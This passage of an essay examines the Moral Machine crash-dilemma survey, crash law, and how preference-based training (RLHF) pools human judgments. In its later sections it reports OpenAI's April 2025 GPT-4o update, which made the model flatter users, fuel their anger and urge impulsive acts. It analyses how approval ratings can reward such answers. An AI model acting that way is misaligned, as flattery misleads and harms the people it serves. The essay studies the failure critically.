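The statistical version exposes a weakness in the car park example. Jaques treats a rule for emergencies as if it governed all driving, but the rule would apply only when a car cannot avoid hitting someone.

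Suppose, for illustration, that self-driving cars make 100 million car park trips a year in a region with 500,000 elderly residents, and that one trip in 10 million ends with a car that must kill either a child or an elderly person. If every car spares the child, ten elderly people die each year. If every car in effect chooses at random, about five do. Always sparing the child therefore raises an elderly resident's yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, and hardly anyone would stop shopping because of that. The rule may still be unjust because it always sacrifices the same group, but that is an objection to unequal treatment, not to the loss of public space.

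The example is somewhat more convincing if the same preference also shapes ordinary driving. Suppose one trip in a million kills a pedestrian, resulting in 100 deaths a year, split evenly between children and elderly people. If cars gave children more room on every trip at the expense of the elderly, the deaths might shift to 30 children and 70 elderly people. That would be 20 extra elderly deaths, compared with five from the emergency rule.

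Goodall made the general point three years before Jaques's paper. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) argues that vehicles constantly weigh dangerous actions against one another, and that those who set the weights should consider how vulnerable people are and whether those people chose or consented to the risk. Patents show that company engineers have worked on the question too. Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and its successor Waymo in which the car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results for each option and compares the totals. Another Google patent describes moving away from a truck even if that brings the car closer to a small vehicle on the other side. These patents do not show what Waymo's robotaxis do on the road.

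### Surveys about risk and about rules

Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to make this kind of decision. Each person saw one drawing of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to either road user made a fatal crash with that road user more likely, and the middle was the safest position overall.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even though this made a crash more likely. The shift was modest, at about nine steps for an empty self-driving car when the number of passengers on one side went from one to five. People who imagined themselves inside the car chose much the same positions, although most people in earlier surveys about certain death had wanted their own car to protect them. A follow-up found that 92% understood that the middle was safest, so they were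 probably not just confused. However, participants faced no real risk when they chose a position on a screen, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money at stake.

Experiments that varied the odds of injury suggest the same thing. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that people were more willing to save pedestrians rather than the driver when the pedestrians' risk was higher. So people's answers about certain deaths are a poor guide to what they want when the deaths are only possible.

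Krügel and Uhl end by suggesting that engineers could train driving software on the judgments of a representative sample. Jaques's objection would apply to this proposal too, because each participant placed one car in one traffic situation, and nobody asked what would happen to cyclists if every car drove that way.

According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), Meder and colleagues asked people whether a car should stay in its lane or swerve in a given emergency, and then let them choose a general policy, "never swerve". Participants thought self-driving cars should be less ready to swerve than human drivers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) describes a similar preference for staying in lane and braking by default, whether or not that gives the best result in the particular case. People with this preference are thinking about a policy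 in something like Jaques's sense, because they accept a rule that sometimes gives a worse result.

### Can a survey answer be right or wrong?

Other philosophers objected to treating public opinion as proof that an act is permissible. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, accuses the project's researchers of assuming that if citizens agree on whom a car should kill, the killing is permissible. Jaques accepted this objection about majorities but thought it secondary. The objection fits the 2017 voting system better than the more cautious *Nature* article.

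In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that it is a category mistake to use such dilemmas as a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for scoring a machine's ethics. A dilemma has no right answer by design, so matching the survey shows only that a machine's answers agree with the average respondent's. His warning applies equally to language models that researchers have since tested on the same dilemmas.

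Jaques says that the site guarantees wrong answers, and LaCroix says that dilemmas have no right or wrong answers, so they cannot both be entirely right. Jaques has the better case about some dilemmas. A visitor who kills a homeless man because the alternative is an executive has made a mistake, even if nobody can say which of the two should die. LaCroix's point about measurement still holds, because the vote count would not reveal the mistake.

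Researchers who still want to use surveys have looked for ways to overrule their results. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) describes a "hybrid" approach that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment. In Paulo and Kirchmair's version, as Hölzer explains it, a policy gains support the more it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights break ties. They find that both the public and the theories are divided on age, so they apply the right to equality and reject favouring the young. This gives a reason to overrule a majority, which the *Nature* article lacked. Hölzer objects that they do not say how to weigh public preferences against the theories, and that the tie-breaker may only repeat a ban on discrimination that some of the theories already contain.

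### What the law now requires

European lawmakers have sided with the equality answer. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires manufacturers to build cars that avoid and reduce harm and put human life first. If a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. This provision turns part of the ethics commission's Rule 9 into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a similar ban for the EU, as Comenius Blog's *Top priority* explains. The regulation is still in force, and its latest version dates from March 2026.

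According to Hölzer, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping allows a car to swerve only if that is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. A car that obeys these conditions avoids the result Jaques feared in her pavement example, because it will not swerve onto the pavement and hit one person to save another in the road.

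Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, argues that braking should be the default in every crash, because a car cannot reliably predict what will happen if it swerves. This rule also treats jaywalkers less harshly than the one Jaques attacked. The car does not steer toward a man because he broke the law, or swerve to shift the danger he created onto a bystander.

Under this default, a car will sometimes hit five people because it may not swerve into one. That conflicts with the preference for saving the larger group, which held up better than any other preference between people when researchers changed the question. Hölzer's answer is partly practical, since current systems cannot always detect how many people are in front of them.

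In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). How well a safety case protects cyclists depends on what it measures, since a test based only on total deaths would pass both program A and program B.

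Ignoring personal features does not guarantee equal treatment either. Bigman and Gray suggested that cars could value lives equally just by not detecting age, sex or class. But Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, including children, and that software may be worse at recognizing groups who rarely appear in its training data. A car with no rule about age could therefore still hit children more often. To find out, engineers would have to test the system separately on people of different sizes and skin tones.

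## What the argument implies for AI trained on pooled human preferences

Jaques's paper is about cars and does not discuss value learning, in which an AI system infers what it should aim at from human choices or judgments, without anyone specifying that aim in full. Applying her argument to chatbots is an inference that works better for some of her points than for others. It is worth trying because the language models behind chatbots learn partly by a method that closely resembles the voting-based car's.

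### How preference-based training works

In preference-based training, a model learns from people's comparisons between pairs of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, one of the car's designers, describes the standard procedure.

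People read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these picks. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is σ(score of *y* − score of *z*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point.

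The car used the same kind of formula as RLHF, with a slightly different curve. Both systems turn many choices between two options into a score, then apply it to cases nobody voted on. But the car's designers fitted weights for each voter before averaging them, while RLHF normally fits one score to everyone's comparisons at once and treats the people who made them as interchangeable.

The car also weighed 23 features that its designers had picked, whereas a reward model takes the whole answer as input. Jaques's complaint about crude labels such as "executive" is therefore less relevant to language models. But a prejudice is harder to remove, because a neural network has no entry for it that engineers could delete, as they could delete the weight for elderly men from the car's list.

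Pooled preferences are only one influence on a finished chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also considers whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its written guidelines.

### Do moral mistakes cancel out?

The usual defense of pooling is that a crowd can be wiser than its members. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a position paper by Conitzer and others, who suggest that idiosyncratic moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate".

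The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic behind this in the eighteenth century. Suppose 101 people vote independently on questions that have a right answer, and each person is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. But if something in the question misleads people so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The votes are still independent, but adding more voters now makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

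A real survey would probably mix both kinds of question. If one question in five misleads people in this way, the majority of 101 voters is right about 79% of the time overall, and even the majority of a million voters would be right no more than 80% of the time. So pointing to the number of people who visited the Moral Machine does not rebut Jaques's complaint about its questions. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, adding an equality option changed most people's answers, which suggests that the form of a question can shift a whole crowd's answers in one direction.

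Chatbot users may share a bias too, since OpenAI reports that their feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. If most people like hearing that they are right, collecting more ratings will teach a model to tell them so more reliably.

The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. Often people simply want different things, and then the question is whose wishes prevail.

### What pooling does to a minority

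Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyze what the car's averaging step does when a population consists of a majority group and a minority group. For simplicity, they assume everyone within a group has the same preferences. They represent each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows what the group cares about. All the arrows have the same length, so nobody gains extra influence from a very large weight, as Voter 3 did in the earlier example.

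The averaged arrow points somewhere between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. If dilemmas of every kind are equally likely, the groups disagree on a share of them equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The minority's share of wins in those disputes is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the minority and the majority. For a minority of 25%, the formula gives these results:

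| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 24.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 20.5% |
| 150° | 83% | 8.8% |

A proportional system would decide 25% of the disputes in the minority's favor in every row. Averaging decides fewer in its favor, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move apart, which is when the minority has most to lose. A separate majority vote on each dilemma would decide none in its favor. The result therefore counts against calling the average a proportionate compromise, but it doesn't support plain majority voting.

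Feffer and colleagues then let the groups misreport their preferences. The majority can exaggerate its preferences away from the minority's until the average equals what it really wants. Whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 25% minority, such an outcome exists unless the angle is about 160° or more. Misreporting matters for a public vote with known stakes, but much less for paid annotators, who have little reason to lie about which of two answers they prefer.

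Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences removes both problems. The minority then wins 25% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But economists have found the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. Jaques also proposed leaving some outcomes to chance, but she meant the choice of who gets hit.

RLHF pools opinions by a different rule. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, so it can sometimes help a minority.

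Scoring answers by their average support against each alternative can also produce odd results. In an invented example, 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Then the model produces C, a clumsier paraphrase of B, and everyone prefers B to C. 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so A scores 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

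Jaques held the Moral Machine's designers responsible for the options they gave visitors. In this example, an unplanned paraphrase decides the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also record only the majority's pick for each pair, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that if the pairs people compare are not independent random draws, there is no upper limit on how far reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can fall short of serving people's preferences on average. Nash learning, which works from the comparisons directly without first fitting a score, has the best possible guarantee. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may do much better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the people doing the comparing are an unrepresentative group of contractors,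 the model follows an implicit voting rule and "not society's preferences".

### When people like each answer but the model is bad

Jaques's slogan that an algorithm is a policy is almost literally true here. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a trained model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

Training can also turn a mild preference into an almost fixed rule. Suppose a model starts by giving two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. In the standard formula, the odds of the first answer after training are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The model gives the first answer 60% of the time when β = 1, 88% when β = 5, and 98% when β = 10. At β = 10, the 40% of people who preferred the second answer would hardly ever see it.

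OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of popular answers producing a bad model. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model's answers flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of users' positive response, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

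This looks like the failure Jaques describes, since users approved of answers one at a time and got a model with a bad general disposition. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

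Much of the harm also has a simpler explanation than a structural one, which is that people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. A chatbot that encourages someone to quit a job in a rage harms that person, whatever it tells anyone else.

A case closer to Jaques's would be two colleagues in a dispute who each ask the chatbot for advice. It tells both that they are right, both press thumbs-up, and the dispute gets worse. Neither rating would reveal the problem. OpenAI does not report such a case, but its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". The company has since promised to block releases over worrying behavior even when user tests look good, which lets expert judgment override user ratings.

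### The Moral Machine as a test for language models

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched the public's preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. In 2025, Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to more than fifty models. Larger open models were generally closer to the human answers, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

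Agreement with the survey is a doubtful measure of good values, even apart from LaCroix's objection to using dilemmas as benchmarks. The site's visitors favored executives over homeless people, so a model that treated the two alike would score worse than one that let the homeless person die two times in three, which would match the survey almost perfectly. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of what the public wants, because equal treatment was the most common choice on status among visitors who used the sliders.

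### Written principles, public input and a test by general adoption

Companies can also write down how a model should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of the company's public guidelines around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being truthful and open, helping people choose for themselves, and attending to those the model's work affects. Written guidelines suit Jaques's argument because whoever writes a rule has to think about every conversation it will govern. The new text, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also one that privately decides what a person "really" wants.

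But the five values often conflict, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI also writes the guidelines and sets the boundaries itself, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Writing a principle down also does not ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update.

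Members of the public could help write the rules. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said that the first draft of the Spec complemented its "collective alignment work". Feffer and colleagues recommend debate alongside voting, and cite research suggesting that the combination works better than voting alone. Discussion can expose a mistake that all the voters share, because someone whom a rule would harm can explain how. However, discussion is slow, and its results depend on who takes part. Jaques's students overlooked the vegan even though they had discussed their rule.

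Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, share Jaques's view that people's stated preferences cannot establish what is right, but make it central to their argument. They add that the Moral Machine's designers made an ethical choice by leaving race out of the dilemmas. If the survey had recorded racial bias and cars had followed the results, the cars would have been racist.

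Their alternative is to derive principles by reasoning and use observation to apply them. One principle is that an agent must be able to believe that the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did this.

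Surveys can still supply the facts needed to make a moral judgment using the principle. For example, researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft, or drivers whether they would ignore overused sirens.

The test is close to Jaques's question about what happens when everyone follows a rule, but it excludes only rules that would then stop working. A chatbot's praise encourages people because they take it as an honest opinion, and nobody would if chatbots praised everything, so flattery fails the test. But a rule that cars should always spare a child at the expense of an elderly person passes, because it would still save children if every car followed it. Jaques rejects that rule because of what it does to elderly people.

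Besides this test, Kim and colleagues require actions to maximize expected benefit and to respect other people's autonomy, which rules out seriously injuring them without their consent. In their traffic example, a driver should brake for a pedestrian even though another car is close behind, because braking only risks a crash, while not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure someone. If a car is certain to kill one of two people, respect for autonomy seems to count against both options.

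### Who decides which world is better?

Jaques tells designers to ask what kind of world a rule would create, but people who agree on the answer can still disagree about whether that world would be good.

Suppose a company has to decide how freely its chatbot should answer questions about drug doses. A strict rule protects teenagers who might overdose, but it leaves someone caring for a sick relative at night without an answer. Two people could agree on whom a strict rule and a looser one would help and harm, and still rank them differently. Unless the company imposes its own view, it needs a fair way to combine theirs. Halpern and colleagues observe that written principles move this problem "one level up", because someone has to combine different people's views to choose the principles, and then use discretion when the principles conflict.

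Jaques could reply that because people are morally equal, some matters should not be decided by vote. That would settle the choice between an executive and a homeless person, but not the question about drug doses, where both rules arguably treat people as equals.

Her argument is compatible with voting on rules like these, as long as people know what they are voting on. A company could show them how two versions of a model behave across thousands of conversations, including who benefits and who is harmed, and ask which version they prefer. It would still need a voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues that engineers already choose one, often without saying so, when they choose the formula that training minimizes. The paper proposes making that choice explicit, since different voting rules have different virtues.

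*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size. That would remove the shortfall that Feffer and colleagues found, but a group making up 1% of the population would still have only 1% of the influence over a rule that could harm it badly.
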